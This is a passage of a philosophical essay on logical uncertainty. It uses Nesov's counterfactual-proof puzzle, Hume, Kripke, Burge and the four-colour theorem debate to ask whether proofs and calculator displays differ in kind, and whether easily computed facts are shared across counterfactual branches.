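Nesov concluded that knowledge, "even 'logical' knowledge", seems to apply only to the event that produced it. An event here is a set of possible worlds, such as those where you went through certain steps and got Even. Your result is excellent evidence about Q within that set, but it carries no special weight outside it, where you should rely on whatever evidence there is. It seemed to McAllister that a coin and two scanners of different reliability would have made the same point. Nesov answered that he wanted to show that even knowledge backed by proof doesn't help.

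Counting cases shows where the 90% comes from. If the old calculator evaluates two trillion formulas, half Even and half Odd, it shows "odd" for 900 billion Odd formulas and 100 billion Even ones. Omega writes your command on the sheets for all one trillion of these formulas, so the command "odd" is correct on 900 billion of them.

For each of those 900 billion formulas, though, Q is Odd, and Omega is obeying a version of you who has concluded from a wrong proof that it is Even. If you had actually applied your method to all 900 billion, you would expect to make about one such mistake. In practically every other case, Omega is obeying a version of you that would not have existed, and it can only predict that version's response.

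The original puzzle has the same feature in a milder form. When Q is Odd, Omega obeys a version of you whom the calculator has misled, which happens one time in a hundred. Since Nesov stipulates that Omega writes on every "odd" sheet whatever you would say after seeing "even", we can fairly judge a policy by its results on all those sheets. But the answer depends heavily on that stipulation. If Omega instead wrote only where you had really worked out that Q was Even, it would write on about 100 billion sheets for Even formulas and on average fewer than one for an Odd formula. In that case, you should tell it "even".

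The variant also requires your method to be at least slightly fallible. Nesov said that even someone who proves something can't be absolutely sure of it. If the method were infallible, a world where Q is Odd could not contain a version of you who had worked out that Q was Even, so Omega would have to predict your response to something that could not happen.

### Whether this throws good knowledge away

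You are as sure as anyone could reasonably be that Q is even, and you accept that it has the same parity in the other branch. Yet you tell Omega to write "odd" there, expecting that answer to be wrong on every sheet where it appears. This looks like throwing away excellent knowledge just when it would be useful.

The usual reply is that an updateless reasoner learns as much as anyone else. You write "even" on your own sheet and would bet on Even at long odds. A policy can make your actions depend on anything you learn, wherever the prior probabilities favour doing so. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* denies that updateless reasoners fear information or refuse to learn. In the commenter's view, being updateless protects you from information, because you can learn something and still coordinate with your counterfactual selves.

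This answers the charge of wilful ignorance, but you still expect the "odd" sheets to be wrong. The updateless reasoner has to accept that as a drawback of a good policy. Nesov had illustrated a similar drawback in March 2009 with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Dai used as his first example. Omega tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After heads, paying only loses you $100, but under Dai's theory you should still pay.

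The comparison only partly supports the updateless side. When the coin lands heads, tails was still a real possibility, and the policy would have benefited you there. But if Q is Even, the worlds where saying "odd" would have benefited you were never possible. You counted them only because you had not yet done the mathematics. Bets on logical coins raise the question of whether you should still count such worlds after doing it. In these bets, a logical fact, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi, replaces the coin toss.

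It is also unclear how much mathematics to set aside. Someone who ignores a proof about Q when instructing Omega still relies on 0.45 being more than 0.05. McAllister pointed out that the agent in Dai's theory can be unsure whether Q is even, but it calculates the expected values of policies without ever doubting which is higher. Nesov agreed that at some level you simply carry out the reasoning, and said he didn't see how to combine this seamlessly with doubts about the ways people acquire knowledge. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the same tension in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. You want to set aside enough logical knowledge to pay Omega, but not so much that you no longer understand the problem and act randomly. In "Counterfactual Proof", Nesov draws the line by stipulating that the old calculator is all you know of in the other branch. The theory doesn't yet specify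 where to draw it in problems without such a stipulation.

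## The case that observing, computing and perfect knowledge differ only in degree

In "Counterfactual Proof", a proof that is almost never wrong counts for no more in the other branch than a calculator's display would. This is easier to accept if proofs and calculators are the same sort of thing, as lukstafi argued in the thread on 1 February 2011. On this view, nobody has direct access to mathematical facts. You observe a calculator's display, a publication or your own reasoning, and any of these can mislead you. Laplace's demon, at the other extreme, has perfect knowledge. Observing and computing would differ from each other, and from perfect knowledge, only in degree.

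Someone might agree that the "even" on the display should not guide what Omega writes in the other branch, but still think that a proof should. If a proof differs from the display only in being more reliable, that person needs some other reason to treat them differently.

### From a stranger's word to the demon

There are at least six ways you might come to believe that Q is Even:

| How you learn it | What you rely on | What it costs |
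|---|---|---|
| A stranger tells you | The stranger's honesty, and a method you haven't seen | One question |
| A calculator displays it | The machine, your typing and your eyesight | A few seconds |
| You work it out on paper | Your grasp of the rules, and your copying from line to line | Perhaps hours |
| You work it out in your head | The same grasp of the rules, and your memory | More concentration than most people have |
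| You and others check a written proof | Several people's reasoning | Days, sometimes years |
| You are Laplace's demon | Nothing that can fail | Unlimited calculation |

You don't see any of the stranger's working, or any of the calculator's unless you open it. When you work on paper, you can see every line. In your head you have only the current step and what you remember of the earlier ones.

The way you should use the result stays the same throughout. Suppose a method gives the right parity with probability r, whichever parity Q has. Starting from 0.5, you get:

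P(Even | the method gives even) = 0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r

If the stranger is right 90% of the time, the odds of Even become 9 to 1. The calculator makes them 99 to 1, and Nesov's one-in-a-trillion method makes them about a trillion to 1. For the demon, 1 − r is zero, so the odds have no finite value.

The six ways don't fall in a single order from worst to best, though. On a long formula, a calculator that is right 99% of the time is probably more accurate than most people's mental arithmetic, but mental arithmetic lets you follow more of the working. Accuracy and access to the working can vary separately, so lukstafi's single scale combines at least two.

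Pierre-Simon Laplace described the demon in his 1814 *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. It would be uncertain of nothing and would see the past and the future alike. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intellect, and that the search for truth brings people closer to it while leaving them infinitely far away. This fits lukstafi's picture well. But the demon has two powers, complete information about the physical world and unlimited calculation, and only the second helps with Q, because the positions of particles are not inputs to the formula.

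The demon's perfect knowledge does differ from the rest in one respect that matters to Nesov's puzzle. Whenever r is less than 1, the worlds where Q is even but the method gives odd have a total prior probability of 0.5(1 − r). When r is exactly 1, there are no such worlds, which is why "Counterfactual Proof" needs a method that is at least slightly fallible. Because this difference appears only at r = 1, it doesn't separate any two methods that a human being could use.

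### Hume on long sums

The idea that calculation yields only probability is much older than the thread. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume accepted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but argued that the people who apply them make mistakes. He thought you should therefore follow any piece of reasoning with a second judgement about how often you have gone wrong in reasoning of that sort. He described reason as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", and said that other causes sometimes prevent that effect. The calculator's diagram has the same structure, with arrows from Q and from the random error.

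Hume supported this with the way mathematicians and merchants behave. A mathematician who has just found a proof doesn't trust it completely. Confidence grows with each rereading, grows more when friends approve, and is highest when the whole learned world agrees. Two independent checks that are each right 99% of the time give odds of 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1. Rereading your own proof gives less than that, because you are likely to miss the same slip twice. This may be why Hume thought friends' approval added more. Merchants don't rely only on the accountant's skill, but also set out their accounts in a way that makes mistakes easier to spot.

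His best argument starts from a long column of figures. Everyone agrees, he wrote, that adding one up gives no more than probability. Now shorten the column gradually until you are adding two single numbers. Nobody can point to the length at which probability ends and knowledge begins. Suppose that you make a mistake in one addition out of 10,000, independently each time. The chance of getting through without a mistake is:

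- 10 additions: 0.9999^10, or about 99.9%
- 1,000 additions: 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%
- 10,000 additions: 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%

The chance falls smoothly, and no length stands out.

Hume denied that knowledge shades into probability. He held that the two are contrary in nature, and that knowledge must be either entirely present or entirely absent. If any single addition were certain, every one would be, and so would the total. Since the total is not certain, no addition is. For Hume, then, all human arithmetic is only probable. lukstafi could accept this, since only the demon would have anything better than probability.

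Hume's step from doubting the total to doubting each addition is questionable. You could be certain of each addition as you do it and still be unsure whether you skipped a line or forgot to carry a digit. Your doubt about the total then comes from copying and memory, so it doesn't show that you should doubt 2 + 2. Hume's argument works better as a description of long calculations, which are what Nesov's puzzle is about.

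### Learning a theorem from a machine

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it doesn't depend on experience and a posteriori, or empirical, if it does. Mathematics is the standard example of a priori knowledge, but Saul Kripke pointed out in *Naming and Necessity* that a person can also learn it empirically. In his example, a computer reports that a number is prime, and nobody has calculated or proved it. If we believe the computer, our belief rests on what we know about the laws of physics and how the machine is built. Someone who did the calculation might know the same thing a priori.

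Kripke was correcting philosophers who thought that if people can know something a priori, they can't know it any other way. He suggested asking whether a particular person knows a truth a priori, instead of classifying truths themselves as a priori or not. This helps with Q, because whether its parity is logical or observational knowledge depends on who knows it and how.

But the example gives lukstafi only limited support. It distinguishes the machine's report from the person's calculation on grounds that have nothing to do with error rates. Kripke thought you can believe something a priori without being certain of it, since you may have misread a proof in a book or made a mistake in a computation.

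The four-colour theorem made this a practical question for mathematicians. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any ordinary flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that the proof works by contradiction. Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They constructed a set of configurations and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that each configuration is reducible, which means that a map containing it can't be the smallest. The set had 1,834 configurations, far too many for a person to check, so a computer checked them.

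The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematics is. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, going through it and seeing that it works, but nobody could survey this one. Mathematicians trusted the part done by computer because they trusted the computer, and that trust rested on empirical facts about machines. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, and that the theorem was the first mathematical proposition known a posteriori.

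This argument is sometimes a poor fit for the continuum, because Tymoczko thought something new had happened. He contrasted the computer's part of the proof with ordinary proofs, which he did not call experiments. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker's reply supports lukstafi's view better. Secco and Pereira report that they held calculation to have empirical aspects whether a person or a machine carries it out. If running a program is an experiment, so is doing long division, and mathematicians had relied on partly empirical grounds long before 1976.

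Another philosopher, Paul Teller, thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the usual sense even if you can't follow it, and so is the proof of a computer that uses our methods. For Teller, worries about errors are about whether the proof is correct. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people who depend on the computer know the theorem only a posteriori, but he denied that they should therefore trust it less, since a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a human's.

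The history gives some support to Prawitz. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the theorem that was short enough for anyone to survey, but the Royal Society took ten years to realise that it was wrong, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*. By Appel's account, when Haken's son presented the computer proof at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

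### The brain as one more calculator

If hand calculation is partly empirical, calculation in the head may be too. In his essay "A Priori" (2007), Yudkowsky argued that thinking is a physical process in the brain, like any other. People call a conclusion a priori because they reached it without looking at anything, but on his account they could learn it just as well by watching the neurotransmitters in someone else's brain as that person worked it out.

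McAllister made the same point about Nesov's puzzle. He said that everything he would call knowledge was like what you get from a calculator display. Suppose the test had asked whether 2 + 2 is even. You might picture two pairs of dots and check whether they match up, or you might go through a formal proof and check that each line follows from earlier ones. Either way, McAllister wrote, you would be relying on an "imperfect wetware calculator", your brain. And if your counterpart's brain gave a different answer, you would want that answer on the counterpart's sheet. He asked Nesov what else "logical knowledge" could mean.

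McAllister's comparison seems right about reliability, but it doesn't settle what Omega should write. A person who holds Q fixed in every branch can agree that brains are fallible, put the probability of Even at slightly less than 1, and use that probability in the other branch too. The fallibility of brains alone doesn't lead to McAllister's answer about the sheets. You also need his updateless reasoning, which judges the command by its results across all the worlds where the other brain gave the other answer.

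Yudkowsky's example also omits that, to learn Q's parity from someone's neurotransmitters, you would need to know which patterns stand for "even" and have some reason to think that this person can do arithmetic. People who do the sum themselves seem to need neither, because they infer a fact about numbers from other facts about numbers. Supporters of a difference in kind disagree with lukstafi about whether these people also rely, without noticing, on a premise about their own brain.

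### The case for a difference in kind

The philosopher Tyler Burge has given the most developed argument that long proofs don't rely on an empirical premise. He started with the role of memory. Nobody can hold a long proof in mind all at once, so you have to remember that you proved the earlier steps. If this amounted to consulting an instrument, your memory, that you have found to be reliable, every long proof would be partly empirical.

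Burge (1993), in *Content preservation*, rejected this description. He discussed Descartes, who admitted that long deductions are more open to error than what you can see at a glance, but still thought them certain if they start from evident premises. Burge set aside the claim of certainty but accepted the rest, and held that knowledge from a long deduction is a priori even though the deduction may contain mistakes. He called memory's role "purely preservative". Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes his definition, which says that such a process adds nothing to your justification and only keeps a belief available with the support it already had. Burge thought the same of the seeing and hearing involved when you learn something from another person.

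In 1998 he extended the argument to computers. Appel and Haken's program went through the configurations much as they would have done themselves, only faster and without getting tired. There are two ways to set out their reason for believing the result:

- The program reported that every configuration passed, and programs like this one are reliable, so every configuration passed.
- Every configuration passed, as the calculation shows.

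Tymoczko attributed to Appel and Haken an argument that has the reliability of computers as a premise. Burge attributed to them an argument without that premise, in which the computer plays the role of memory. On Burge's account, they may accept the printout unless they have some reason to doubt it, such as learning that the machine was faulty. They had to test the program beforehand, but those tests only established that the machine could do their reasoning for them.

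Several philosophers have argued similarly. *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* rejects the objections that these proofs depend on claims about reliability, that the machine or program may contain errors, and that using a computer brings in an experiment. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, but they don't extend his conclusion to every machine. They imagine training a neural network to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours. Even if it made no mistakes in testing, its verdict would give only an empirical reason for belief, because nobody could say how it reached its answers. But they think people can know a theorem a priori if an opaque system writes out a formal proof of it and a program that automates human proof-checking accepts the proof.

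If a priori knowledge depends on transparency rather than reliability, these kinds of knowledge don't lie on a single scale from worse to better. A transparent program would give a priori knowledge even if it occasionally failed, while an opaque one would not, even with a perfect record. But this challenge depends on a sharp line between transparent and opaque programs. Nobody could follow all of Appel and Haken's computation in practice, and people understand programs to very different extents. If a program is transparent when you understand it well enough, there will be borderline cases, and the distinction will again be a matter of degree.

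lukstafi's side has a good argument from fallibility, but it proves less than it seems to. Sight and hearing can both mislead you, and that doesn't make them the same sense. In the same way, a proof and a display could each be wrong 1% of the time and still give you different sorts of reason. A proof that Q is Even uses premises about numbers, which hold in every branch if arithmetic does. Your reason for trusting the display includes the premise that this display showed "even", which is false in the other branch. Somebody who wants to carry proofs between branches but leave displays behind could appeal to this difference.

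lukstafi could answer that you followed the proof in this branch only, and that you are relying on having followed it correctly. Burge would say that this is not one of your premises. The dispute therefore comes down to whether "I worked it out and got Even" is part of your evidence or just describes what you did. Nesov took it to be part of the evidence when he tied a proof to the event that produced it.

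Burge's view would also partly answer Drescher's question about whether reading a theorem prover's screen counts as mathematical reasoning. On that view, it counts if the prover does steps that you understand and could have taken yourself. The implication for the box in Drescher's own problem is less clear. The predictor works out a digit of pi and, in effect, reports a result by putting money in the box or leaving it empty. If reading a screen can count as reasoning, you need some further reason to deny that looking in the box can too.

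Burge's argument barely applies to the old calculator, however, because it justifies trusting a machine by default only if you have no reason to doubt it. Nesov tells you at the start that this calculator is wrong 1% of the time. Taking that into account means reasoning about the machine's record. The same would be true of your own arithmetic if you knew that you got one long sum in a hundred wrong. Wherever the puzzle gives an error rate, working out the answer and looking it up lead to the same calculation, even if they differ in kind when nobody has raised a doubt.

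### Doubts about doubts

Treating every step of reasoning as one more piece of evidence leads to an awkward regress, which Hume described. You make a judgement and then correct it for your tendency to make mistakes. But the correction is also a judgement and may be mistaken, so you should correct it too. Hume thought that each new doubt would weaken the original belief, "and so on in infinitum", until nothing was left of it.

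With Q, doubt can't reduce the probability of Even to zero, because you would then be certain of Odd. It should pull you back towards 50%. Suppose you are 99% sure of Even, and then allow a 1% chance that your reasoning was worthless and left you where you started:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9851

If you apply the same doubt to that result, you get about 0.980. After n rounds the probability is 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.99^n, which is about 68% after 100 rounds and approaches 50% as n grows. That limit is the "total suspense of judgment" that Hume said the argument should lead to.

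Hume was wrong, though, that this must happen however small each doubt is. If the first doubt is 1%, the second a hundredth of that, the third a hundredth of the second, and so on, the probability never falls below 98.5%, even after infinitely many rounds. Also, not every doubt pulls you towards 50%. If you aren't sure whether the calculator is right 98% or 100% of the time, and think the two equally likely, the average is still 99%. Whether the regress destroys belief depends on the size and direction of the doubts, and Hume gave no reason to think they stay large.

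Hume did not accept the sceptical conclusion himself. He wrote that nature has made us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel", and he thought that after the first correction or two the reasoning becomes strained and stops convincing us. This explains why people stop correcting themselves, but it doesn't show whether they are right to stop. *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* notes that Hume presented the argument to support his own account of causal reasoning.

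In his reply to McAllister, Nesov raised a different problem, which remains even if the doubts shrink. He granted that all knowledge is in some sense like a calculator display. But to think about how a method might fail, you have to use some particular procedure, and he located logic at the level "where you just perform the algorithm". In the original calculation, for example, you use the display by dividing 0.495 by 0.5 to get 0.99. If you treat that 0.99 as another display, this time in your brain, you need the chance that your brain divides correctly, and combining that with what you had before takes more arithmetic. If you treat every such step as a display, you never reach a number, so at some point you have to do the arithmetic and use the answer.

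Lewis Carroll made a similar point in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't draw the conclusion, and asks Achilles to add, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. It then asks for another premise linking the longer list to the conclusion, and so on. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise still has to draw the conclusion.

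Computer proofs have the same structure. In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer (1986)*, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that the proof of the four-colour theorem needed more use of the computer. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. A proof-checking program could check that proof. In 2005 a mechanical proof system checked a complete proof of the theorem. This leaves much less for a person to take on trust, but somebody still has to run the checker and accept its output.

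Nesov's argument shows that you can't treat everything as evidence at once. It doesn't show that some pieces of reasoning are beyond doubt, or that logic is a special set of facts you can never get wrong. You can doubt the division and do it again, relying on the second division to check the first. Any calculation can have either role, so lukstafi can accept the argument and still say that no particular calculation differs in kind from a display. But lukstafi can't say that all knowing consists of looking at outputs.

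### Ways of knowing and the facts known

The continuum concerns how people come to know things, so it doesn't show that the parity of Q is the same kind of fact as the position of a coin. Kripke separated the question of whether someone knows a thing a priori from the question of whether it could have been otherwise. The second question is about the world, and its answer doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

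Kripke used Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When he lectured, nobody knew whether it was true, but he argued that it was either necessarily true or necessarily false. You can check by direct computation whether any particular even number is the sum of two primes, and the result could not have been different. An infinite mind could search through all the numbers and find out whether the conjecture is true. Kripke did not know whether a finite mind could find out, but the conjecture's truth or falsity would be necessary either way.

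The coin in the sealed box shows, without relying on unsolved mathematics, that different kinds of facts can be known in the same way. Reading the scanner is the same sort of activity as reading the calculator, and both leave you 99% sure. But shaking the box differently could have changed how the coin landed, while nothing anyone did could have changed Q.

Tymoczko's argument seems to make this move. He concluded both that people know the four-colour theorem a posteriori and that mathematics has empirical content. The evidence about computers bears on the first conclusion, which concerns how mathematicians learned the theorem. The second concerns what the theorem is about, which is maps and colours whether a person or a machine checks the cases. Prawitz accepted the first conclusion without saying that mathematics had lost its special place among the sciences.

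The inference fails in the other direction too. Kripke held that people discovered some necessary truths by observation, such as that the evening star is the morning star. He also thought there were probably truths that people know a priori but that could have been false. So even if Burge is right that proofs and displays give different kinds of knowledge, this alone wouldn't show that Q is the same in every branch.

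McAllister had a separate reason for treating the two kinds of fact alike. He found it more illuminating to see the parity of Q as a physical fact about what certain kinds of mechanisms would do in certain circumstances. If that is right, a formula and a coin are alike in themselves and not only in how we find out about them. But it is hard to say which mechanisms count. The old calculator is a mechanism, and when Q is Even it shows "odd" 1% of the time. To exclude those cases, you have to require that the mechanism work properly, which for a calculator means giving the answers that arithmetic requires. The physical description then depends on the mathematical fact it was supposed to replace.

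This limits what lukstafi can conclude from the continuum. It supports weighing a proof, a sum and a display by their reliability, at least once you have a reason to think about their reliability, but it doesn't establish whether Q could be Odd in the branch where the display showed "odd". lukstafi suggests that two branches share a fact if it is easy enough to compute. This uses the difficulty of finding something out to decide whether the thing itself can vary, and that step needs its own argument.

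## The proposal that only easily computed facts are shared

lukstafi's tentative way of supplying that argument was to redefine "logical". On this proposal, a fact is logical if all legitimate counterfactuals share it. lukstafi then doesn't have to show that hard arithmetic could have been different, only that people can legitimately suppose it different.

Under this proposal, not every fact that mathematics determines counts as logical. Mathematics determines the googolth digit of pi, but a counterfactual in which that digit is different might still be legitimate. lukstafi thought that facts a calculator can compute probably count as logical. Q seems to be one of them, since an old calculator evaluates it immediately. If so, Q is the same across the branches, and the probability of Even in the "odd" branch is 99% or 50%, depending on whether you count the counterfactual display as evidence.

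### What counts as legitimate

The proposal fits the view that proofs and displays differ only in degree, because ease of computing also comes in degrees. It also suits a reasoner with limited abilities. Before the test, such a reasoner might want to plan both for Q being Even and for Q being Odd, even though mathematics rules out one of those cases, but it doesn't need a plan for 2 + 2 being 5.

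This advantage is smaller than it looks, because you can hold a fact fixed without knowing what it is, as Pearl's twin network does with Q's parity.

The definition is also circular until someone explains "legitimate". If the only legitimate counterfactuals are those that keep all of mathematics fixed, then every mathematical fact is shared, and so "logical" in lukstafi's sense. If counterfactuals in which Q has the other parity are also legitimate, then Q's parity is not logical. Both positions satisfy the definition, so we can't use it to choose between them. Ease of computing would remove the circularity if it could be defined exactly.

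### Computable by whom

One attempt would be to say that branches share a fact if a certain reasoner can compute it in at most N steps, with at most a certain chance of error. Somebody then has to choose the reasoner, the number of steps and the chance of error. Three examples show how much depends on this:

| | In your head | On a laptop, in one second | With unlimited calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
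| 2 + 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| The 10,000th digit of pi | no | yes | yes |
| The next bit from a cryptographic generator with an unknown seed | no | no | yes, after enough output |

The value of 2 + 2 is shared under any plausible standard of easy computation, but whether the 10,000th digit of pi is shared depends on the standard. William Shanks spent years computing pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873, but they were wrong from the 528th onwards, and nobody noticed until the 1940s. The 10,000th digit would not be shared if the standard were what Shanks could easily compute, but it would be if the standard were what a laptop can. It would be strange if the invention of computers had changed which facts could vary between branches. lukstafi could reply that the standard depends on who is doing the supposing, but then two people discussing the same counterfactual could disagree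 about the digit without either being wrong.

The limit on errors causes similar trouble. If the limit is 1%, one reading from Nesov's calculator is barely enough to make Q shared. If it is 0.5%, two readings that agree are needed. Whether Q could be different in the other branch would then depend on how many times you had pressed the button.

A cryptographic generator stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long stream of bits that looks random. Say the seed has 256 bits and you have watched 512 bits come out. There are 2^256 possible seeds and 2^512 possible strings, so almost certainly only one seed fits what you have seen. The next bit then follows from your observations and the generator's design by calculation alone. Whoever chose the seed can compute that bit at once, but if the generator is secure, you can't do much better than trying seeds one at a time, which would take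 more than 10^57 years at a trillion seeds per second.

It seems right that the next bit could have been different, because somebody chose the seed and could have chosen another. If the generator's maker had published a fixed seed as part of the design, the next bit would be a fact like the digit of pi. The difficulty of computing the bit measures how well the seed is hidden, which has little to do with whether the bit could have been different.

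You could also measure difficulty by the length of the program needed rather than its running time. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers an idealised predictor that favours the simplest patterns that fit its data. A short program can generate all the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. A powerful predictor of this kind therefore has probabilities that already reflect the digits of pi, and it can't treat a distant digit as uncertain. By this measure, even the googolth digit would be shared.

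Any cut-off also creates a problem for facts that take one step more than it allows. Suppose that branches share every fact that takes at most a million steps to compute, and that Q takes a million and one. A branch where Q has the other parity still contains the correct result of the first million steps, so the error must come in the last step. That step may be no harder than 7 + 5, which branches also share. The branch would then have to contain everything needed for an easy inference but not its conclusion.

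The most serious objection comes from lukstafi's own continuum. According to *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about a coin in an opaque box and uncertainty about a remote digit of pi both depend on your circumstances. A tool for seeing through the box would help with the coin, and more computing power would help with the digit. If looking and computing differ only in degree, it is hard to see why branches should share what is easy to compute but not what is easy to see. The word on the display is about the easiest fact to find out in Nesov's story, yet the counterfactual changes it. lukstafi therefore has to limit the proposal to facts that people compute, which brings back a difference in kind between computing and observing.

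### Calculators and boxes

Nesov later drew a contrast that doesn't depend on difficulty, in a comment on Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Another commenter had imagined a safe that you could open as soon as you solved a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe would feel just like not knowing the answer, so the commenter saw no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

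Nesov replied that people can be unsure about the whole collection of possible worlds, or about their place in it. He thought uncertainty about a logical fact was more like the first kind. For example, there might be 100 worlds, each with a working calculator and a closed box, where half of the boxes are full. Working out that Q is Even tells you what all 100 calculators will show, but finding your box full tells you only that you are in one of 50 worlds, and the boxes in the other 50 are still empty.

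Nesov's own unreliable calculator falls between the two. Suppose that it works in 99 of the 100 worlds, as in McAllister's version of the puzzle. When you see "even", you learn something about Q, and therefore about all the worlds, but you also learn something about which world you are in. Information theory gives a way to divide this up. A display that is equally likely to show either word provides one bit of information. The share of it that concerns Q depends on how often the calculator is right:

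| Calculator is right | Information about Q | Information about which world you are in |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 bit |

At 50%, the calculator is just a box. This fits Nesov's remark that there is no clear line between the two. He thought that whether an observation is more like a calculator or more like a box depends on the structure of your collection of worlds and on your prior probabilities over it.

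Scanning the coin in the sealed box is like using a calculator if the worlds split after the shaking, and more like opening a box if they split before. Finding out about the coin is equally hard in both cases.

This seems to bring Nesov closer to McAllister, whose worlds all agreed about Q, than he was in 2011, when he was willing to include histories with false arithmetic. It improves on the computability test because it explains what it means for worlds to share a fact. But it doesn't settle which collection of worlds to start from. Someone who starts with worlds of both parities will treat the calculator as a kind of box, and the contrast doesn't show that this is a mistake.

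### What Laplace's demon would share

A contributor to *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* pointed out that you could define a coin toss so exactly that it, too, had only one possible result. You would insist that the question was about this toss in this world, and refuse to discuss tosses that came out differently. People don't normally do this, because it wouldn't reflect what they know, but Laplace's demon knows enough to do it for every toss.

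In a deterministic world, the laws and the complete state of the world at one time determine everything that happens afterwards. "If the laws are L and the earlier state was S, the coin lands heads" is then a logical fact, because the second part follows from the first by calculation alone. The demon also knows L and S. If branches share everything the demon can compute from these, they share the result of the toss, the calculator's error and the word on its display, so there is no "odd" branch for Omega to visit. *Time's arrow greater than decision theory* makes the same point about choices. Given deterministic physics, it makes no sense to consider actions you could have taken, because no such actions exist, yet the world is full of agents who consider the future when they choose.

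lukstafi has two ways to avoid this collapse. One is to choose a reasoner much weaker than the demon, which leads back to the question of which one. The other is to share the "if" sentence but let S be different, so that an "odd" branch exists and has a slightly different past. That seems more natural, but it abandons ease of computing as the test. The demon knows S as well as it knows 2 + 2, so what makes S variable must be that it is a physical fact.

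### Bets on the past and on the laws

Philosophers face much the same problem when they ask how someone who believes in determinism should choose. As McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if the laws are deterministic and you had chosen differently, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different. In Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, this becomes a bet. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one of them:

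| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now takes Bet 2. Suzie believes both that her choice is free and that the past and the laws determine it.

Causal decision theorists usually hold the past fixed and imagine a tiny violation of the laws just before the choice. P is about the past, so it has the same truth value whichever bet Suzie takes. If she gives P a probability of p, the bets are worth:

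Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 looks better by $9 whatever p is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory recommends a certain loss over a certain win. The error resembles that in the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, where half of the combinations used in the calculation could not occur.

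One repair is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr has argued that the past in a deterministic world does depend counterfactually on the present, and *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that causal decision theory then gives Ahmed's preferred answers. But Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, shows that the problem can return. Suppose you have strong evidence both for some deterministic laws and for a description of the distant past, and together they imply that you will lower your arm. You are asked whether you accept the two together, and you answer by lowering your arm for yes or raising it for no. You should surely lower it. But in any world where you raise your arm, the laws and the description can't both be true, so "no" is the correct answer there. If you judge each option by the worlds where you take it, raising your arm is therefore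 guaranteed to give the correct answer.

According to Schwarz, the problem is that the facts outside your control are not closed under logical consequence. You don't control the laws or the past, but what you do follows from them, and you do control that. Easily computed facts aren't closed under logical consequence either, because many easy steps can make up a long calculation whose result is not easily computed.

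In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren consider adding impossible worlds, where you act differently even though the past and the laws stay the same. This helps with bets on the laws, but Suzie would still take Bet 1 unless they also changed the theory in some other way.

### Holding fixed what a decision does not affect

The philosopher Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes a different test, which is to evaluate an option by holding fixed the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. He supports this with the example of a lottery drawn by a machine that works by pure chance. You turn down ticket 17, and 17 wins. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, so people hold the draw fixed. The company also had a second, identical machine. If it had used that one, 17 might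 not have won, so people don't hold the draw fixed when they imagine this.

Nobody could have computed the draw in either case. The relevant difference is whether the supposed change is one of the draw's causes. This gives "legitimate" a meaning that doesn't depend on difficulty, but it also means no single list of shared facts works for every counterfactual. For your own decisions, you would hold fixed the value of 2 + 2, the 10,000th digit of pi, the result of a coin that has already landed and, if the seed has already been chosen, the generator's next bit.

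Kment's test can also distinguish between two facts when the demon could compute either one from the other. In a deterministic world, the laws together with yesterday's state are true in exactly the same possible worlds as the laws together with tomorrow's state. Your decision doesn't affect the first combination, but it may affect the second, because tomorrow's state may partly result from what you do.

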